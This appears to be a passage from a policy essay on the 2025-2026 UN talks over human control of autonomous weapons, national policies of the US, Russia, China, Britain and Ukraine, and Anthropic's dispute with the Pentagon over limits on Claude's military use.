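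The main provision of the December 2025 draft was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. States were to ensure this in several ways. A human in a responsible chain of command would assess the legal obligations. The people using a weapon would limit its targets, area, duration and number of attacks so that they could anticipate and control its effects. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning in the field. Other provisions called for legal reviews, realistic testing, measures against automation bias, and internal procedures for investigating possible violations.

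The adopted text still requires control and human judgement, and specifies how people are to exercise them, according to the Chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Accounts by the Chair, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch show how much changed around that requirement:

| | December 2025 draft | By the final text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
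| Law that human control serves | International law, "in particular" the laws of war | The laws of war only |
| Ethics | The chain of command gives "due regard" to ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account from the design stage | No reference |
| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, with a small exception for training and countermeasures | The Chair cut the paragraph in the last week |
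| Permitted targets | "Military objects" | The limit was already gone from the July draft |
| Understanding the weapon | States should ensure that commanders and operators understand its capabilities and limits | It must be possible to understand its use and expected effects |

The change in the last row could matter a good deal, because an engineer at the manufacturer may be able to understand a weapon that the commander who launches it does not. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair explains that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text ensures only that people can understand. He is right that no state can guarantee what an officer understands. But armies routinely test pilots before letting them fly, and they could also test officers before letting them launch autonomous weapons.

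The Chair also said he had cut the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut. Without the paragraph, the text gives less guidance on the stage before mass production, when a government can most easily stop an unlawful weapon.

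The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December draft had not. The ICRC considered this requirement essential for applying the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. On 3 September the Chair apparently tried to save the requirement by explaining what the terms meant, but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains none of them. Campaigners regret losing these words most, and on this point the text is roughly back where it was in December.

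The wording on legal reviews of new weapons seems to have become firmer. The December draft said that states *should* conduct them. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey listed the paragraph on these reviews among those that use "must", according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. Turkey then played down the word's effect, at least for itself, saying that each "must" only reflects duties a state already has and that Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that makes such reviews compulsory.

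Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the weaker text. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text was "substantially diluted in the last hours". The agreement is still worth having because governments that disagree about almost everything else in this field have accepted that using autonomous weapons lawfully requires human control and judgement, which makes it harder for any of them to deny this later.

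### Whether control has to be constant

The agreement does not specify when a person must exercise control. Turkey says that control does not have to be constant or direct, and that the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a human authorised beforehand.

The December measures give considerable support to Turkey's position. A commander can carry out nearly all of them before launch by setting the area, the duration and the types of target. Only deactivation might require someone to act after launch, and a timer could do that instead. The ICRC's proposals restrict what the weapon may attack, and they also do not require a person to watch it throughout its flight.

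Control before launch is only as effective as the limits, however, and the December draft contained no numbers. A commander who draws a line around 100 square kilometres of farmland has set "a defined perimeter". Whether that area is small enough depends on how many civilian vehicles are in it and how often the software mistakes them for targets, so negotiators can't sensibly set one figure for every battlefield. They could instead require the commander to record an estimate of false matches before launch, which an investigator could later check for honesty.

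There is also a dispute about whether the control requirement is new. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the Chair moved the clause from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This suggests that the clause adds a requirement for these weapons beyond the general rules. Turkey rejects that reading. If Turkey is right, a state that ignores the clause breaks the law only if it also breaks an older rule, such as the one on precautions.

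### The conference of November 2026

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

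Other counts of support differ because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the CCW. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states had backed a United Nations resolution in October. That resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", a word that can also cover documents without legal force.

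None of these majorities could decide the matter, because the CCW works by consensus and any of its 128 members can block a decision. Yeni Şafak reports that, according to the conference president, the mandate says "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or a non-binding text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open".

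Russia had set out its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September. It said that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for more preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form and method. Under that approach, Russia itself would judge whether its operators had enough control over the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

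The United States objects partly to the wording. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, it has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". It has long argued that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, so no single level can suit both a ship's gun and a loitering munition. Reuters reports that the United States and Russia both favour national guidelines over a binding treaty. Israel has likewise argued in earlier rounds of talks that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

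The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, as the three governments say, but they don't explain how anyone would enforce such a general rule against software. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, a court needs to know what the commander expected, and armies rarely reveal that. A rule that allowed only tanks, warships and similar objects as targets would be easier to check. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia said they found propane tanks among the objects the drone's software would recognise, and under such a rule that alone would be strong evidence of a violation.

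In March, ThePrint reported that the Chair had described another argument for new rules, that existing law leaves gaps in accountability. A ban on certain targets would also help with accountability, because prosecutors could ask who had loaded the forbidden target profile. It would help less when the profile was lawful and the software misread a vehicle.

Supporters of binding rules also disagree about whether to stay in Geneva. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the issue would resolve nothing, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the outcome put the decision off for two more years. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere by majority vote. In 1997, states took a similar route to ban anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. The ban reduced the use of mines even among some states that did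 not join, but Russia has laid enormous numbers of them in Ukraine. A treaty without the main military powers would probably leave out most of the armies best able to build autonomous weapons.

In a 2025 statement, the United States called the Geneva group the best forum for work on these weapons, and Russia said in September that discussing them elsewhere would be counterproductive. Both may believe this, but the Geneva group is also the forum where either country can block a decision.

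In Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that governments have options besides a treaty or doing nothing. They could make political commitments, or agree on rules that cover human rights and security as well as harm in war. A political commitment to publish test results would have some value even if no court could enforce it, but governments could easily abandon it during a war, when it would matter most.

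### American policy

The United States already has national rules that are more demanding than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" suggests. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that people can readily understand. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

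Several kinds of weapon are exempt from that review, including operator-supervised guns that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. That exemption makes sense, since an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. Semi-autonomous weapons are mostly exempt too, which gives manufacturers a reason to describe a drone as semi-autonomous. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver is more worrying than the exemption for defensive guns, because urgent needs tend to arise in wartime, when armies have the least time for testing.

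The 2023 directive is an internal Pentagon instruction, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. No outside body decides whether a level of human judgement was "appropriate". A June 2026 order calls for an update, but the 2023 directive remains the policy until the Pentagon issues a new version.

Other plans suggest where an update might go. American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it, and the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Monitoring is weaker than approval because strikes go ahead even when the officer monitoring them falls behind, whereas strikes that need approval wait. Monitoring alone may make good sense for moving a surveillance drone to a better position, where a mistake wastes some fuel. For attacks on vehicles, it would make the consequences of an overloaded headquarters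 much worse.

A new directive could still be stricter than the old one. The most useful addition would be a rule for recommendation software, which was involved in far more American strikes in 2026 than any autonomous weapon is known to have been.

### China, Britain and Ukraine

China supports a ban in principle but defines narrowly what it would cover. Its 2022 working paper for the Geneva group listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count, one with an off switch would not qualify. China considers weapons acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. At the September meeting, it welcomed the group's report and asked for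 a mandate that everyone could accept.

British policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so Britain and Turkey are fairly close on timing. Britain also wants the work to stay in the CCW, and said in September that the next step should have broad support.

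Ukraine's stated rule is stricter than either, because its defence ministry says a person makes the final choice of target. But the reported tests in Crimea and the accounts of the Hornet drone make it hard to know how the ministry applies the rule. Ukraine has stronger reasons than most countries to keep the details secret. It also has a reason to want clear limits, because Russian drones are already searching its cities for targets.

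### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the American military could use Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude was already in use on classified military systems when the dispute arose in early 2026. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

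Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. The Pentagon replied that the military, not a supplier, must decide how it operates within the law. It also said that existing law and policy already restricted the uses that worried Anthropic.

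The Pentagon's first point is partly persuasive. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an army can't base its plans on a supplier who may object in the middle of a war. But a manufacturer who knows that a product will fail at a certain task is usually expected to say so, and may refuse to sell it for that task. The argument from existing policy is weaker, because the directive on autonomous weapons allows for a waiver and the Pentagon can change it.

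On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant to protect military systems from sabotage and other hostile interference. He had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security.

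Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public position. In April a federal appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate challenge, declined to suspend a second designation while that case continued. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided what limits a supplier may place on military use.

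Anthropic's limit would have done little about the targeting described earlier, even if the company had won everything it asked for. Maven's users reportedly used Claude to prepare for strikes on Iran, but people approved the targets, so the weapons were not fully autonomous. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, including xAI.
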